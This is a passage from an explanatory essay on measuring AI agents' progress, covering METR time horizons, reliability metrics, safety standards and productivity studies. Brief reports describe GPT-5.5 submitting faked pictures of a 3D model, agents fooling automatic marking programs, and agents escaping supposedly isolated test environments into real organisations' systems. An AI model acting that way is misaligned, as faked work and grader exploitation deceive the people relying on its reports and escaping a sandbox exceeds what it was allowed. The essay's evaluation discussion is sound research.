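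Some of the improvement comes from how the agents were set up, not from the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, explains that the newest agents worked in pairs. One did the job, and the other acted as the client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back until it met the brief or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the others $50, because Fable 5 costs more to use. The freelancers' median price was $200, so an agent that spent its whole budget would not always be much cheaper than a freelancer.

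The second agent could not replace the human evaluators. The automatic judges that the researchers tried inflated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D model and looked at its shape could tell.

The index may understate what agents can do. The freelancer's version counts as a success by definition, and evaluators know which version is the reference. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes they reviewed, even though the projects had already accepted them. A second freelancer judged against the first in the same way would presumably score below 100% too. The index also leaves out most back-end programming, where agents are strong, because evaluators cannot easily judge it in a web browser. But it also excludes jobs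 that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which may be harder for agents than a fixed brief. A score of 15.8% therefore does not mean that agents could do 15.8% of all remote work.

### Rejected research and a successful port

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

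The same month, Jarred Sumner described how AI agents had helped him port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Porting means rewriting a program for a different language or environment while keeping its behaviour the same. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 167 eight-hour days to read that much code. Sumner cannot have read it all closely in 11 days, so he must have relied mainly on automatic checks.

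A port is unusually well suited to such checks because the old program already defines what the new one should do for any input. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript programs, so they can check what a new version does without depending on how its code is written. This avoids a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a correct solution could fail because it gave a function a different name from the one the tests expected. An agent can run thousands of such tests, find the failures and try again without asking anyone.

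The researchers' questions came with no comparable tests. An experiment can run without errors and still be the wrong experiment, or too weak to support its conclusion, and a test suite would not detect this. The agents had to choose experiments and judge whether the results supported their conclusions, and the researchers thought they did both badly. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers had also spent a long time on their own answers, so they might have been hard to please. A fairer measure would include attempts by capable researchers new to the questions, for the same reason that METR included human changes in its study.

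Someone had to decide that the port was worth doing, settle how to translate the parts with no direct equivalent, notice when the agents were going wrong and say when the work was finished. Sumner supplied much of this judgement, and as Bun's creator he was better placed to do so than almost anyone. He was not neutral, since Anthropic, which sells coding agents, had bought Bun in December 2025. The port is still a large piece of useful work despite the favourable setting, because plenty of valuable programming consists of changing old code without changing what it does.

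Passing the tests does not rule out every failure, because users may depend on behaviour that nobody thought to test, much as nobody included the moon in the requirements at Thule. One way to look for such gaps is to run a large number of users' programs on both versions and compare the results. A team with fewer tests, or an engineer who knew the code less well, should not expect to finish the same work in 11 days.

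An agent can remain just as capable in an unfamiliar setting. In several incidents in 2026, developers tested agents in environments they wrongly thought were isolated. The agents reached real organisations' systems, and their skills still worked there.

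## How progress could be measured

A benchmark score gives little idea of how hard the solved tasks are, and it stops distinguishing between models once the best ones approach 100%, as happened with ARC-AGI. METR, which ran the trial with experienced developers, tries to avoid both problems by measuring tasks by how long they take people. Its measure is now one of the most quoted in AI, but it doesn't show how reliable a model is or whether people get more done with it.

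### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

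METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks the attempts.
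3. People review suspicious attempts, in case the model exploited a flaw in the marking instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.

The curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The number β sets how fast success falls each time the tasks double in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

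80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39/β).

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. A model with a five-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 90 minutes if β were 0.8, but only 27 minutes if β were 0.4. Someone who needs a model to succeed four times in five therefore needs the 80% horizon rather than the headline 50% figure.

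Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. They thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold each year.

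### Running out of long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the test tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 of 228, but the new set soon had too few hard tasks as well. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The estimates had also become more sensitive to METR's analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

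The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of them and used an expert's value instead. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

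A constant error in the human times does not change the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR had, their quick times would make the newest models' horizons too short.

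Equal jumps in the horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, unlike the later rise from o1 to Opus 4.6.

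METR must also choose how to score cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. It completes the task properly in four, fools the marking program in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if METR discards those attempts, and each choice would lead to a different horizon. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for anyone who wants usable work, but it may underestimate what the model could have done without cheating.

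METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company or project, and a program can score the results. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their success rate dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running tests.

In November 2026 METR published new estimates using longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs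 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Reliability over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. As with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, even a small chance of error at each step matters over 100 steps if the agent cannot undo a mistake:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes only 37% of 100-step tasks if it can't repair its mistakes. Real agents can often repair theirs. If the model notices and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and its success rate rises to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

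The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

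An average success rate also conceals whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on one task. Take two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so p is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task and a consistency of 0.2², or 0.04. A user could learn which jobs to give the first agent but would have to check everything the second one did. An agent that fails everything is also perfectly consistent, so the figure is useful only together with the success rate.

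Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures to evaluate 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and office tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

Success rates rose much more than reliability over the period. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models coped well when a tool failed or returned data in a different format, yet many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' confidence matched their average success better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

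These results cover two benchmarks, with one set-up for each. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They also point out that an agent can be acceptable in one job and not in another. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who reads its code but unfit to issue refunds by itself.

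### Safety standards and failure-free miles

Engineers who build aircraft controls work with much lower failure rates than AI researchers do. Safety standards set *safety integrity levels*, roughly limits on how often a safety function may fail. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared these limits with the error rates of image classifiers. In one general industrial standard, the levels range from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000, and in aviation from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in a billion.

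The best ImageNet classifiers of the time made errors on more than 1% of images, even with five guesses per image. That error rate would meet only the lowest level in the industrial standard. A camera system that processes ten images per second handles 36,000 in an hour, so a 1% error rate means 360 mistakes an hour. To meet aviation's lowest level, one mistake in 1,000 hours, it could get only one image in 36 million wrong, which requires an accuracy of about 99.999997%.

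Lohn concludes that "brittle" is a misleading word for image classifiers. By aviation standards, they do not work well even in the conditions they were designed for. Their accuracy fell gradually as images became less like the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because the levels apply to a whole function, not to each part. A car takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and missing her in one may not matter if the software detects her in the next. But the errors may not be independent, just as they weren't in Ariane 5's two measuring units. A classifier that fails on a person pushing a bicycle may fail in every picture.

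To prove that a rare failure really is rare takes an enormous amount of testing. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were safer than American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let r be the chance of a death in one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

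(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

If the cars were exactly as dangerous as people, r would be 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95% confidence that they are safer, a record without deaths must have had at most a 5% chance of occurring at that rate. This requires e^(−rn) = 0.05, so

n = ln 20/r ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers could still easily fail, because it would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Waymo's 100 million miles by July 2025 also span many versions of its software, and miles driven by an old version may not fully count as evidence that a new one is safe.

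### What a score is evidence of

The miles would also have to come from the roads where the cars will be used. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the conditions of a test are part of any claim about performance, not a qualification to add afterwards. One of their examples is California's reports of how often test drivers had to take over from driverless cars, which the state does not present as a ranking. Suppose one company reports 10 takeovers in 100,000 miles of quiet suburbs and another reports 30 over the same distance in a city centre. Even if both reports are accurate, they cannot show which company has the better software.

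Lin and colleagues say anyone comparing two systems should state what ability they mean, what events they counted, how many opportunities there were for those events to happen, under what conditions, and who collected the data. An operator usually has the best records of its own system but also has an interest in the result, which is a reason to publish the method and have others repeat the analysis.

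*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height, and it applies to "reasoning" in a language model for the same reason.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, describes several ways to check construct validity. *Content validity* asks whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. METR's tasks cover self-contained programming fairly well but a programmer's whole job poorly, since none of them involves a colleague who changes the plan. *Convergent validity* means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree less well with tests of something else.

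*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the last two in mathematical terms. In the simplest model, a test score is

score = λ × ability + error,

where λ is the strength of the link between the test and the ability. If the scores and the ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests of one ability is the product of their λs. Two mathematics tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If a vocabulary test correlates with both of them just as strongly, the mathematics tests may be measuring something broader, such as the size of the model. Leaked questions could also push up scores on both tests together, so agreement between benchmarks is not enough by itself.

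### Results in use

A company that buys an AI system usually wants to get more work done or to get better work. Field trials, such as METR's trial with developers, can measure this directly, but they are slow and small, and the tools may be out of date before the results appear.

Counting what people produce can cover far more people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted software output, and MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

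A bottleneck could explain the difference between activity and releases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, testing and review take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, and the team can produce 30% more releases. Speeding up the coding further would help very little. Even if it took no time at all, the team could produce only 56% more. But activity is not the same as speed, and programmers may simply have made more small changes. A count of releases has its own gap, because it misses improvements in the quality of each one.

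AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Someone needed these tasks done, which gives the figures an advantage over a benchmark. But OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, and its researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. If they assigned more ambitious tasks as the agents improved, the table understates the improvement.

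From August to October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to examine how fast the company was improving its models. It estimated that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. It comes from tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

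### Whether benchmark trends show real progress

METR and Epoch AI regard the rising trends as evidence of real progress. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth outside software, including in self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although the horizons were very different. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index without using human times, and the best scores on that index also rose faster after April 2024 than before. People who trusted the trend have sometimes predicted too little progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out in February, she wrote that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative.

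In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care METR took over its tasks but rejects the premise that human time measures difficulty, since some things are quick for people and hard for computers, and others are the reverse. Nguyen and Fithian's results partly answer this objection. They found that human time was a good guide to how hard METR's tasks were for AI, except for those between 2 and 30 minutes. But these results cover only software tasks chosen by METR, and Marcus's main complaint was about people who extended the trend to all kinds of work. In 2025 he mocked a prediction that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks of more than an hour. OpenAI's figure of 23% for March 2026 suggests that he was right to doubt it.

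Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The sample is a good reason to distrust any particular time horizon, but a weaker reason to distrust the growth rate, which barely changed when ErnestScribbler varied the times for humans to complete the tasks.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the reliability study with Rabanser, doubt that higher success rates make agents dependable. Kwa and colleagues list greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes among the main reasons for the longer horizons. These views seem to conflict because the two groups use "reliability" differently. Suppose an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 40% to 70%. It must have become more reliable at the individual steps, and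 its horizon will grow. But its consistency between runs rises only from 0.04 to 0.16, so a user still can't predict whether it will succeed.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct comparison with real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that the 80% horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

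OpenAI's table shows how both sides could be right. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grows. The agents got much better at long tasks, but their success rate still fell so gradually with task length that only very short tasks would bring it up to 80%. The 80% horizons are much shorter than any task in OpenAI's table, so they are only a guess. METR, by contrast, finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks. OpenAI could test this explanation for the slow growth at 80% by having each new model attempt the same set of past research tasks,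 including many that take a person less than an hour.
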